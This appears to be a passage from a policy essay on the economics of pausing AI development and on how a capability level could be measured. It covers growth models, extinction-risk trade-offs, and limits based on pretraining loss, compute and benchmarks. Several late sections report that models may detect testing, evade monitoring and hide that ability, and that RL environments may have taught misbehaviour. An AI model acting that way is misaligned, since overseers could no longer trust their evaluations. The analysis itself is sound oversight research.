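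Their full model allows for that, since automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. When they assume AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. When they assume machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

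Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks growth will be faster than even the fast case. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) he predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in a later version of Jones and Tonetti's work. He expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. The remaining bottlenecks, such as energy, would then no longer be human, and the value of σ would no longer matter much. He also notes that Jones and Tonetti's historical data end between 2017 and 2023, before recent models could have affected them.

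The disagreement is mostly about how general the next systems will be. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise traces the divide to whether bottlenecks will be a serious constraint. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or looking after a confused dementia patient at night. McCluskey's forecast requires robots to master, within about four years, whichever of these tasks growth depends on. That would be hard, especially since factories would still have to build the robots in large numbers.

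### Electricity in 1880

Matthew Barnett, who compared an AI pause with pausing electricity in 1880, assumes that AI will become able to substitute for human labour generally. Jones's weak links mainly affect when growth would accelerate rather than rebutting Barnett, because Jones's model also produces explosive growth once machines can do every essential task. In his 2025 talk, Jones said he expects AI to change things profoundly over 25 years, despite having spent his career studying steady 2% growth.

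Jones and Tonetti even supply some of the best evidence for Barnett. They calculate that about 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, even if the machines they already used had kept improving. Better machines for the same tasks soon run into weak links, and most growth comes from moving machines into new tasks. The estimate depends heavily on how easily tasks can be substituted for one another, and it falls to 57% if substitution is harder than they assume, but that is still a large share.

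A stop at a capability level would be less drastic than that freeze, because firms could still apply existing models to new tasks. Barnett's choice of date also makes a pause look worse than it would be today. In 1880 electric lighting was barely out of the laboratory, so there was little to spread, whereas AI models in late 2026 can already do much professional work. A fairer comparison would fix the design of motors and generators at some later date and let factories keep installing them. Owners would still gain a lot from rearranging their factories, but they would never get the machines that depended on better motors.

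If Jones is right, a two-year pause would give up little in the first decade, because weak links would have held back the gains anyway. A stop with no end date would rule out automating the last weak links, which produces nearly all the growth in his model.

### What shareholders would lose

In a May 2026 post on Bayesian Investor, McCluskey also estimated how a pause would affect share prices. His central estimate is that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would immediately fall 27.8%, or about $20 trillion. This is one investor's model, and he built it partly out of concern for his own portfolio, about a third of which was in a single chip company.

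In one scenario, an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028, at roughly the level of the best models released in 2026. Progress slows to a fifth of its normal speed, and spending on training falls by 90%. The scenario assumes that progress runs at half its unrestricted rate after the pause because some regulation would remain. Without the pause, markets would have expected economic growth to climb to 30% a year by 2040.

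In the central case, AI developers immediately lose 69% of their value, chip companies 56%, and the largest cloud and internet companies 34%. Companies outside AI lose 12% but recover almost completely within a year, which leaves the whole index down by 17.6%. The lasting losses fall on people who own AI shares.

McCluskey tested several of his assumptions:

| Assumption varied | Immediate change in the S&P 500 |
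|---|---|
| How central AI is to growth, low to high | −22.5% to −31.8% |
| How far AI's value depends on new training, low to high | −22.2% to −31.2% |
| Both of the above together | −18.9% to −35.9% |
| Growth in available computing power, slow to fast | −24.1% to −30.8% |
| Progress after the pause, 75% to 30% of the unrestricted rate | −24.5% to −30.3% |
| Length of the pause, one to four years | −27.5% to −29.6% |

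It is odd that a four-year pause would cost barely more than a one-year pause. Part of the reason must be that regulation continues to slow progress after his pause. In 2040, AI revenue is $26 trillion with the pause and $201 trillion without it. Another reason is probably that he expects markets to overreact at first. His tests leave out the assumption that matters most, the path to 30% growth. Someone who accepts Jones's slower scenario would expect AI shares to fall much less.

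Even a correct forecast of share prices would be a poor measure of what society gives up. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, and when competition cuts the price of using a model a thousandfold, most of the benefit goes to customers rather than to profits. But some of AI companies' expected profit would come at the expense of other firms or workers, and losing it would hurt society much less than it hurt shareholders. The estimate does show who would lobby against a pause and roughly how hard.

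### Gains outside GDP

Some losses would barely show up in growth figures. Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, suggests on his blog Conversable Economist that if AI-assisted research gave people now alive several more decades of healthy life, that could matter more than extra output. A person who finds the economic case for AI unconvincing might still want that. But medicine has weak links too. Researchers may use a model to find a hundred promising drugs, but they still have to test them in patients and wait for the results.

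A lasting stop after the 2023 call for a pause would have prevented smaller gains that have already arrived. Jones described one from mathematics in his 2025 talk. After spending a couple of hours at his whiteboard solving a model of the best size for a population, he gave the problem to o1 Pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released well after GPT-4. It returned five pages of correct equations in five minutes. Jones says it has made mistakes since, but so do he and his research assistants.

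Jones and Tonetti's 2026 paper is another example. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches and summarises large numbers of sources, to find out which tasks American industries had automated and when. They call this their "heroic measurement". It made it feasible for two people to study 70 years of automation, but it also made the results somewhat less certain. If the true rate of automation were half what the tool reported, machines' estimated advantage over people in yearly productivity growth would fall from at least 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

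Even a single step between models can matter. If Anthropic had stopped at Opus 4.6, the people who used Fable 5 in METR's pilot experiment would have needed nearly twice as long to do the same work.

Software security is harder to count as either a cost or a benefit of stopping. Defenders would miss out on better tools for finding and fixing flaws, but if the stop held everywhere, attackers would miss out on them too. Jones, who has separately modelled when the danger would justify giving up AI's growth, thinks weak links delay the gains from AI more than the harms, because an economy needs almost all its links to improve before it gets the large gains, while an attacker needs to break only one. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones (2026) cited Anthropic's Mythos as an example of how quickly the harms could come.

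## How much risk would justify giving up those gains?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes the economy grow much faster but could kill everyone in any given year. He asks how long a society should run it before switching it off for good. He made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works, so they are not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

### When to switch it off

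Let *g* be the economy's yearly growth while the AI runs, *d* the yearly risk of extinction, and *T* the number of years the AI runs. Consumption per person starts at 1 and reaches exp(*gT*) after *T* years, where exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The chance that everyone is still alive by then is exp(−*dT*). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount for ever. He sets the utility of death at zero.

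He also needs a measure of how good a year of life is at each level of consumption, which economists call utility. In his first version, utility is *u* plus the logarithm of consumption, or *u* + *gT*. Here *u* is the value of a year of life today, measured in years of average consumption. Jones sets it at 6, because standard estimates value a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. A planner who cares equally about everyone then chooses *T* to maximise

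exp(−*dT*) × (*u* + *gT*)

Running the AI for one more year adds *g* to the survivors' utility, but it also puts everything they already have, *u* + *gT*, at risk with probability *d*. The planner should continue until the two are equal, so *g* = *d*(*u* + *gT*), which rearranges to

*T* = 1/*d* − *u*/*g*

If the risk is 1% a year and growth is 10%, *T* is 100 − 60, or 40 years. The planner accepts a 33% chance of human extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption.

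If the risk is 2% a year, the formula gives a negative number, and the planner never turns the AI on. The first year of growth adds *g* and the first year of risk subtracts 6*d*, so the AI is worth starting only if *d* is less than a sixth of *g*. For 10% growth, the limit is 1.67% a year. If AI adds four percentage points to growth, as agents do on average in Sytsma's simulations for RAND, the limit is 0.67%. If it adds half a point, the limit is 0.08%.

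Jones also assumes that the economy stops growing when the AI is switched off, which makes switching it off look worse than it would be. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) instead assumes that the economy would keep growing at 2% a year without AI. With nearly the same utility function, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15.

### How quickly extra consumption loses value

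Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. Economists usually assume that it is worth less. They describe how much less with a number called relative risk aversion, the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. Logarithmic utility has a relative risk aversion of 1. If it is 2 instead, and a year of life today is still worth 6, utility at consumption *c* is

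7 − 1/*c*

Another year of running the AI now adds only *g*/*c*, and the planner stops when this gain equals *d*(7 − 1/*c*). With the same 10% growth and 1% risk, the planner stops when consumption reaches 1.57 times today's level, which takes about 4.5 years. Humanity has a 96% chance of surviving those years.

| Relative risk aversion | Years the AI runs | Final consumption (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
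|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The answer changes so much because extra consumption loses value faster than life does. When risk aversion is 2, the first doubling of consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.5 and the second raises it to 6.75. No amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Someone who dies loses all of this utility, so as people get richer, they risk losing more for a smaller gain.

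Jones also considers an extreme case, in which AI instantly makes consumption infinite but carries a one-off risk of extinction. Without the AI, the economy would grow by 2% a year. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner would accept a risk of at most 7.1%, and with 3, at most 2.6%. With 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that last result "unappealing", and it is a good reason not to rely on the 40-year answer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) extend his work to several kinds of AI takeover and reach a similar conclusion. With realistic risk aversion, their planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if some risk remained. This conclusion reverses only if utility has no upper limit.

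### If AI also makes people live longer

A cautious planner accepts far more risk if AI also saves lives. In Jones's second model, AI raises growth to 10% and may also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The largest acceptable one-off risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% with a risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with a risk aversion of 3. Longer life doesn't lose value the way extra consumption does, because the planner is risking years of life to gain more of them.

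Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds his whole calculation on longer lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die of something. He puts the average remaining life expectancy at 40 years. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching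 it would then lengthen the average life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it immediately kills everyone. This is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, and if it added two years, about 5%. The 97% therefore depends mostly on how much superintelligence could do for medicine, which nobody knows.

Jones's planner is more cautious even about a cure for ageing. With Bostrom's very low death rate and a risk aversion of 2, Jones's second model gives a risk limit of about 50%. Most of the remaining difference comes from Jones's lower starting death rate and his discounting of the future.

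Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk each year. Among the cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year justifies waiting about eight months, a 50% risk justifies more than nine years, and a 5% risk justifies no wait.

These waits are probably too short. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year (one in 40). Only about 0.75% of the world's people die each year, which is the figure Carlsmith uses. Most people alive today are young enough that they are unlikely to die soon, so fewer would die during a short delay than Bostrom assumes. With 0.75% in his formula, the eight-month wait becomes about eleven years. The correct wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

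A pause is often worthwhile even on Bostrom's numbers, but he would put it later than Ralston would. He recommends moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it, because researchers learn most from the system itself. He also points out that a breakthrough against ageing without superintelligence would justify a longer wait, which helps Ralston's case for specialised models.

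Bostrom counts only people now alive, leaves future generations for other work, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing, and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Many people would agree with Häggström that losing all future generations is much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Jones admits a similar gap in his own model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than Bostrom or Jones calculates.

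### From a shut-off to a capability stop

Jones's planner can end the danger by switching the AI off, but a capability stop leaves existing models running. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of using a model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of creating a stronger one. A stop removes only the second, so it has to come before the models in use become too dangerous.

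Jones's utility functions can still give a rough answer for a permanent stop. Let *r* be the planner's discount rate plus the yearly risk of extinction. If consumption grows at *g* forever, the future is worth 6/*r* + *g*/*r*² with logarithmic utility, and 7/*r* − 1/(*r* + *g*) with a risk aversion of 2. Suppose consumption grows at Sytsma's rates of 2.0% with AI tools and 5.8% with agents, the tools carry no extinction risk, and the planner discounts the future by 2% a year. The extra growth from agents then justifies a yearly extinction risk of up to 0.40% with logarithmic utility, but only 0.07% with a risk aversion of 2. Over a century, these yearly risks add up to a 33% and a 7% chance of extinction, respectively.

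This comparison assumes that agents' fast growth continues forever, which favours agents, but leaves out any medical benefits, which favours stopping. It also assumes that the risk never falls, so it can't show when a pause would be better than either stopping permanently or carrying on.

Jones also assumes the yearly risk stays constant while the AI runs, but people usually worry that it grows with capability. His rule still works if *d* changes over time, because the planner stops once the current year's risk outweighs that year's growth. The next table shows two invented paths of rising risk, again with 10% growth.

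| Yearly risk of extinction | Risk aversion of 1: years, total risk | Risk aversion of 2: years, total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% |
| Starts at 0.5%, rises 0.1 points a year | 9.4 years, 9% | 4.8 years, 3% |
| Starts at 0.25%, doubles every two years | 5.2 years, 4% | 4.1 years, 2% |

Rising risk makes the bold planner stop much sooner but hardly affects the cautious planner, who would have stopped early anyway. On the path where risk rises fastest, the two stop only about a year apart. So if risk climbs quickly with capability, people who disagree about how much wealth is worth can still roughly agree on when to stop. But they would need to know where on the path they were, and both rising-risk paths start out safer than the constant-risk one.

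Proposals for the real transition allow much higher risks than these. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has suggested limiting each company to a 1% monthly risk of existential catastrophe. Over a year, that adds up to about seven times the highest risk Jones's planner would accept for an AI that brought 10% growth. Such a limit makes sense only if the dangerous period is short or the rewards are much larger than Jones assumes.

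Gan models a limit close to that one, using the group's judgement that developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. In one plan, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path up to a year late. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These figures depend on guesses about how productive safety research is, but they show how much a temporary delay could achieve if that research works.

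Jones's planner also decides for the whole world, whereas real developers have rivals who may carry on if they stop. The planner gives everyone the same growth. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who starts with half the average consumption would want the AI to run for about 11 years instead of 4.5, provided their own income also grew by 10% a year. A programmer whose pay didn't rise would get nothing in return for the risk and would never want the AI switched on.

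### Paying to make AI safer

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that society will develop AI anyway. He starts from the $10 million at which US agencies commonly value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per person. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

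The baseline is a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. With a risk aversion of 2, and without counting future generations, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

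None of these inputs is known precisely, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In about 65% it was at least 1% of GDP, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". The case for spending more is stronger than the case for any exact percentage, because the percentages depend on how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

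A delay gives up GDP to reduce risk, so it can be valued in the same way as spending on safety. After allowing for the ten years that pass first, Jones values removing a 1% risk of extinction at about 1.2 years of GDP. Sytsma's median cost for a one-year delay is 60% of a year's GDP, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. Across Sytsma's plausible range of costs, the required cut is between about 0.2 and 3 percentage points.

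## Can a capability level be defined and measured well enough to stop at it?

The 2023 open letter asked developers not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4, but it gave no way to tell which models those would be. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the more specific suggestion of basing limits partly on pretraining loss. Anthropic, METR, the AI Futures Project and others soon replied. Most of those who replied thought loss was worth tracking, but hardly any thought it was enough.

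### Pachocki's proposal

To measure pretraining loss, researchers give a model text it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each actual next word. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow, including "chocolate". Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability of "chocolate", do the same for the other words in the text, and average the results.

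Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.2, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2. The losses are 1.61, 0.69 and 1.61, which average 1.30. A better model that gave "chocolate" 0.4 and the other words the same probabilities would average 1.07. Raising *e* to the power of the average loss gives the perplexity, which is 3.7 for the first model and 2.9 for the second. A perplexity of 3.7 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 3.7 equally likely words.

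In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict an enormous body of data. If he is right, a falling loss (prediction error) gives some warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. An earlier experiment in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) supports him. Models with the same loss performed about equally well even when they differed in size and amount of training data, and some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain value.

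OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. The steep fall begins with GPT-5.3 and continues through GPT-6.2 Astra to a model that OpenAI has not released. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way loss was measured produced the shape of the curve, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. thezvi doubts that Ord is right, but the faster rate is estimated from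 models spanning less than a year.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and he thinks developers may not be testing for them. The range includes 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, where a model's uncertainty about the next piece of code equals that of a coin toss. Nobody has given a reason why new abilities should appear there, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's losses were around 0.9 just before the acceleration. At the new rate, they would fall to 0.7 in about 15 months, so its models would reach the range around mid-2027.

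David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) quotes Pachocki proposing that developers first agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and how to look for holes in each model's safety case before anyone used the model. The range is not itself the limit, which developers would base on loss "and other measurements". They would also name a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour, and nobody would cross the limit until researchers had reached that milestone. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

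His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before answering. He expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable as the loss falls, partly because models will more often detect that they are being tested.

This would be a pause at a capability level. Pachocki left open where the first limit should be, what exactly would lift it and who would judge. The milestone for lifting the limit may be harder to define than the limit itself. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, wrote that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. If he is right, such a pause could easily become an indefinite stop.

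### Equal losses, unequal models

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not measure anything the model learns later from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. The exact losses come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary.

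| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The comparison of GPT-4o and o1 is sound. Their equal losses suggest that OpenAI built both on the same pretrained model or very similar ones, so the 15.5-point gap between them must come almost entirely from later training and from letting o1 reason for longer. That gap is large, given that the frontier score on Epoch AI's public index, which uses a similar scale, has been rising by about 16.6 points a year. However, outsiders can't reproduce Anthropic's scores because most of the tests behind them are private.

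A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The table also contains some evidence for Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, so their training after pretraining was more similar than that of GPT-4o and o1. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. Loss seems to be a reasonable guide to ability when later training stays about the same, but developers can change that training whenever they like.

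Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how quickly models would keep improving if their pretraining loss were capped. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of each one's pretrained base model, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from that loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress under a cap on loss would continue at about 52% of the normal pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Two years under such a cap would still add about 14 points.

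Ivanov doesn't know whether this holds for the leading companies' models. He also treats his result as an upper limit on how much a cap could slow progress, since developers who could no longer improve pretraining would work harder on everything else. Kaplan considers that shift dangerous in itself. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically scored practice tasks, and has evidence that faulty environments helped cause some of the recent incidents. A cap on pretraining would push developers to do more of this training, which may have taught models to misbehave.

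A cap on loss would also push developers towards software. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that pretraining gives a model about three bits of information per token (a word or part of a word). Reinforcement learning on a long task may give it one bit per million tokens, because the model learns only whether it succeeded. The paper tentatively concludes that reinforcement learning therefore produces deep skill in the tasks developers choose and much less general improvement. If so, a cap on loss would be good at preventing the broad surprises that worry Pachocki, but it would do little to hold back coding agents, because automatic scoring works best on code.

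### Loss per token and loss per character

Software splits text into tokens before a model reads it, and each company splits it differently. Manheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token is lower, and its models would look closer to any shared limit on that loss than they were.

The remedy is to divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokens, such as the number of characters:

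loss per character = loss per token × (tokens ÷ characters)

The figures below are invented. Two companies test their models on the same file of 1,000 characters.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Total loss | 200 | 217.6 |
| Loss per character | 0.200 | 0.218 |

If the limit barred any loss below 0.70 per token, company B would break it and company A would be well within it, even though A's model predicts the file better. B's loss per token would have to fall to 0.625 for the two models to predict the file equally well.

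Several OpenAI employees told Manheim that the adjustment was easy and that they had not meant to propose a specific formula. Manheim objects that others shouldn't have to explain to OpenAI why its rule needs adjusting to be fair.

The conversion works only if both companies use the same text, and at present they don't. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. A neutral body could fix this by keeping a secret set of test documents. Developers would have a reason not to train on these documents, because a model that had memorised them would have a lower loss and reach the limit sooner.

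### Gaming and stored-up progress

A developer facing a limit on loss would want the measured loss to make its model look less capable than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project. A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero could still be extremely capable, but a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite.

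Auditors would catch that trick at once, but milder versions also work. If a developer flattened its model's probabilities so that the correct token got 45% wherever it used to get 50%, the reported loss would rise from 0.69 to 0.80. At the recent rate of decline, loss takes about eight months to fall by that much, yet the model could still rank the same token first every time. An auditor could probably undo this change too. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where it is unclear whether a developer is cheating, such as when it starts training models to predict several tokens at once. They think auditors would need to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. Manheim thinks loss is still harder to fake than most other measures.

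The AI Futures Project's bigger objection is that researchers would keep finding better training methods that the limit barred anyone from using. These methods would accumulate, and a company that broke the rule, or a rival that stole them, could then advance very quickly. Carlsmith cites a rate at which the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, two years of unused progress would let the same computers do the work of eight times as many. A pause releases this backlog when it ends, but under an open-ended stop the backlog keeps growing, which increases the reward for breaking the rule.

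Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on loss would be good but "less good than other pacing proposals". The alternatives they discuss include moving computing power out of research that makes models more capable and making companies wait before using new models. They admit that these alternatives also let progress build up. They would like Pachocki's proposal much more if it restricted research on training methods too. They also suspect that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, the limit would come too late to prevent what they fear most.

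### Kaplan's counter-proposal

Kaplan wants developers to keep tracking loss and also to measure a model's general ability once all its training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would combine these measures with Amodei's plan for a waiting period after each new model. He says Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and others.

These measures are closer to the dangers people worry about, and they would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. A few days earlier, thezvi had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests to loss without naming one. Kaplan's reply only partly answers him, because it gives no value at which anyone should stop. The ability to evade monitoring is especially hard to measure, since a model that is good at it may also be good at hiding it from testers. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and says there is not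 yet a solid science of alignment.

### Limits on training compute

Existing laws mostly use a simpler measure, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶. Before a run starts, its developer knows roughly how many operations it will take. The count can include reinforcement learning and doesn't depend on how text is split into tokens.

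The same number of training operations produces a better model every year. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, often far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, adopted at the start of the year, would have allowed most of that year's Claude models.

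To hold capability still, a regulator would have to keep lowering the compute limit. At the rate Carlsmith cites, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ after two years and 1.6 × 10²⁴ after four. Nobody knows the right rate in advance, and if the regulator's estimate were too low, capability would creep upwards. A limit on loss would handle this better, because loss falls when pretraining methods improve as well as when runs get bigger. One METR employee, speaking for himself, preferred loss to compute for this reason.

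A limit can also apply to all the computing power a company uses for AI research instead of to each run. Stein-Perlman prefers this kind of cap because experiments need computing power, so a shortage would also slow the discovery of new methods. He thinks limiting how capable a model may be is a bad way to pace AI, whichever measure is used. In February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that regulation would become more diffuse and complex once developers could get no further with larger pretraining runs. It recommended more transparency and oversight at technical bottlenecks. Neither approach sets a capability level at which to stop. A company with a fixed amount of computing power still improves its models, but more slowly.

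### Benchmark indices

Test scores seem a more natural way to define a capability level, but a single test soon becomes outdated. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A limit based on MMLU would no longer distinguish good models from much better ones.

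An index avoids this by combining many tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of explanatory notes, describes how Epoch's index does it with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its usual form, the chance that a model of ability θ succeeds on a test of difficulty *b* is

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Take a model with an ability of 150 and set *a* to 0.1. It would succeed 73% of the time on a test of difficulty 140, and 12% of the time on one of difficulty 170. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Models don't need to have taken the same tests, and researchers can add harder tests as the old ones fill up.

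The index measures the finished model, including what it learned from reinforcement learning. Developers can forecast loss and compute before training, but a model can be tested only once it is at least partly trained. A rule against creating a model above a certain score would therefore need a safety margin, or tests at intervals during training.

Two indices can also give different answers. *Epoch AI*, from the same set of notes, explains that Anthropic adapted Epoch's method and added hundreds of tests, most of them private. Few tests link the two versions, so a score of 150 on one is not equivalent to 150 on the other. For a legal limit, somebody would have to choose the tests, keep them secret and decide how much each should count. Developers with different strengths would argue over these choices. Even skilled evaluators are finding the work harder. The title of Kinniment and colleagues'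 November update for METR describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Tests of dangerous abilities and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Someone who wants to stop because of a particular danger could test for that danger directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. Evaluators compare how often the two groups succeed. In their safety frameworks, several developers name dangerous abilities in advance and specify which would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards.

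This is the only measure here that starts from the harm. A company can also keep improving its models until they reach the dangerous ability, so society gives up less than it would under a general cap. However, a model that fails the test may still succeed with better instructions or tools. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to do what policymakers expect of them, even though the safety commitments that 16 AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul depend on them. Pachocki's point about unforeseen abilities also applies, because evaluators can only write tests for dangers they have thought of.

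The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the US Congress in September 2026, and it has not become law. With a list of traits, lawmakers do not have to choose a score, and courts are used to applying words such as "reasonable" that have no exact measure. But most AI abilities come in degrees. If a law prohibited systems that can pursue a long task without supervision, for example, a court would have to decide whether the ban covers a coding agent that works alone for a day.

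In November the magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If that is correct, the bill would go further than a stop, and Ralston, who wants firms to adopt today's models more widely, could not support it.

### Do any of these measures track professional work?

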